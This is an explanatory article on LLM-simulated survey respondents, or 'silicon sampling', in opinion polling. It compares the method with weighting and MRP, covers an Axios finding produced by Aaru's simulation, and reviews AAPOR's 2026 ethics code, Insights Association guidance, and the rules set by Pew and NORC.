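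Some established methods go further. A national poll of 1,500 adults would include about three people from Wyoming, too few to estimate the state's opinion on their own. A pollster can still produce an estimate with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which fits a regression to all 1,500 answers, predicts the opinion of each type of person and weights those predictions by how many of each type live in Wyoming. Newspapers publish such estimates as polling, although nearly all of the answers behind them came from other states. Eckman's slides place synthetic data at the end of a timeline that runs from random samples with high response rates, through falling response rates, to opt-in samples, so an LLM can be seen as one more step away from asking everybody.

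The reply refutes the claim that pollsters must never estimate opinions they have not asked about. It does not show that weighting and simulation are the same, because weighting uses answers that people have just given. In the earlier weighting example, if support among the young dropped from 60% to 30%, a new poll would show total support falling from 44% to 38%, while a purely synthetic survey might show no change. MRP also responds to new answers, though less reliably for Wyoming if opinion there moves differently than it does elsewhere.

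The assumptions are also easier to examine in the older methods. A pollster can publish the weights and the regression, and a critic can recalculate the result without one of the variables. Rothschild and colleagues say an LLM instead uses a generative process that may go beyond the human data in ways nobody can see.

The objection doesn't apply to every use of simulated answers. A company deciding how many umbrellas to order can use a good forecast without giving anyone a voice. It is also fine to publish a forecast of public opinion if it is labeled as a forecast, as election forecasts are. But forecasters would have to keep surveying people to check that their forecasts were still accurate, because the twins' past accuracy would be only weak evidence that their current answers were right.

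By this reasoning, a rectified estimate is much closer to a poll than a purely synthetic one. When people change their minds, the gap between their answers and their twins' answers changes, and so does the estimate. The argument is strongest when the pollster has plenty of human answers for every group it reports on.

### What pollsters allow

In the spring of 2026, the news site Axios reported that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The startup Aaru had produced this finding with a computer simulation that involved no human respondents, according to The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026). The finding may have been about right, but readers had no reason to suspect it was a prediction. Axios later added a clarification.

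AAPOR's members amended their ethics code in June 2026 to deal with such cases. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll", a "survey" or anything similar, since those words imply that the answers came mainly from people. By this standard, the common phrase "synthetic survey" is a misnomer. Rothschild and colleagues also avoid "synthetic sample", because generating answers is not sampling.

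The code does not ban synthetic data, but researchers who publish it must identify the AI-generated cases, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. If a sample mixes people and simulations, they must say so when describing it. They must also state what they used AI for, how people checked its output and what limitations the AI tools introduced. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list for everyday use from July, repeats these requirements.

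The number of human responses is probably the most useful item to disclose. A company that reports "10,500 responses" with a margin of error of 1 point would have to add that 500 came from people. The code has no separate rule for calculating a margin of error for AI-generated answers, but its instruction not to claim more precision than the methods justify should rule out counting 10,000 twins in the usual formula.

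People will still argue about mixed samples, because the code reserves the word "poll" for data whose primary source is people but doesn't define "primary". In a rectified study with 500 interviews and 10,000 twins, 95% of the records are synthetic. But if the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers is 0.20, the twins add the equivalent of about 20 interviews, so almost all of the information comes from people.

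The code also has larger gaps. Researchers have to explain how they generated the answers, but the code does not expressly require them to name the model and its version, which can change the results. They must say how they validated the output, but if this is unknown, they can comply by saying so. Nothing requires a company to publish its average error on questions that people have also answered, which is the figure a buyer most needs. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, but its members are the ones who pledge to do so, and a startup can sell synthetic answers without employing any members.

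Market researchers have a somewhat looser standard. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, a US trade body, tells researchers not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers "without appropriate validation". This would allow a company to claim equivalence once it has validated its method, though "appropriate" could cover anything from one old benchmark to a test on dozens of new questions. AAPOR's rule on the word "survey" applies however accurate the data are. The difference makes sense because a client choosing a package design mainly needs a good prediction, while published polls are supposed to report what the public thinks.

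Pew is stricter than either body about its own work. Two days before Pew published the digital twin experiment, Deane set out its current rules, which exclude using AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion". The experiment is consistent with this because Pew compared the twins with people and did not present the twins' answers as findings about the country. People choose Pew's research topics and write its reports, but staff may use AI to write computer code, sort open-ended answers into categories, help with copy editing and turn finished research into social media posts. When AI plays a meaningful part in the research, Pew promises to describe its use in the methodology.

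NORC, which runs its own probability panel, AmeriSpeak, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, which covers the promise and pitfalls of simulated respondents. NORC is also exploring how to use them. The program of JSM (2026), a large annual statistics conference, lists an August talk on integrating synthetic respondents with probability-based panels of people, co-authored by NORC's Leah Christian.
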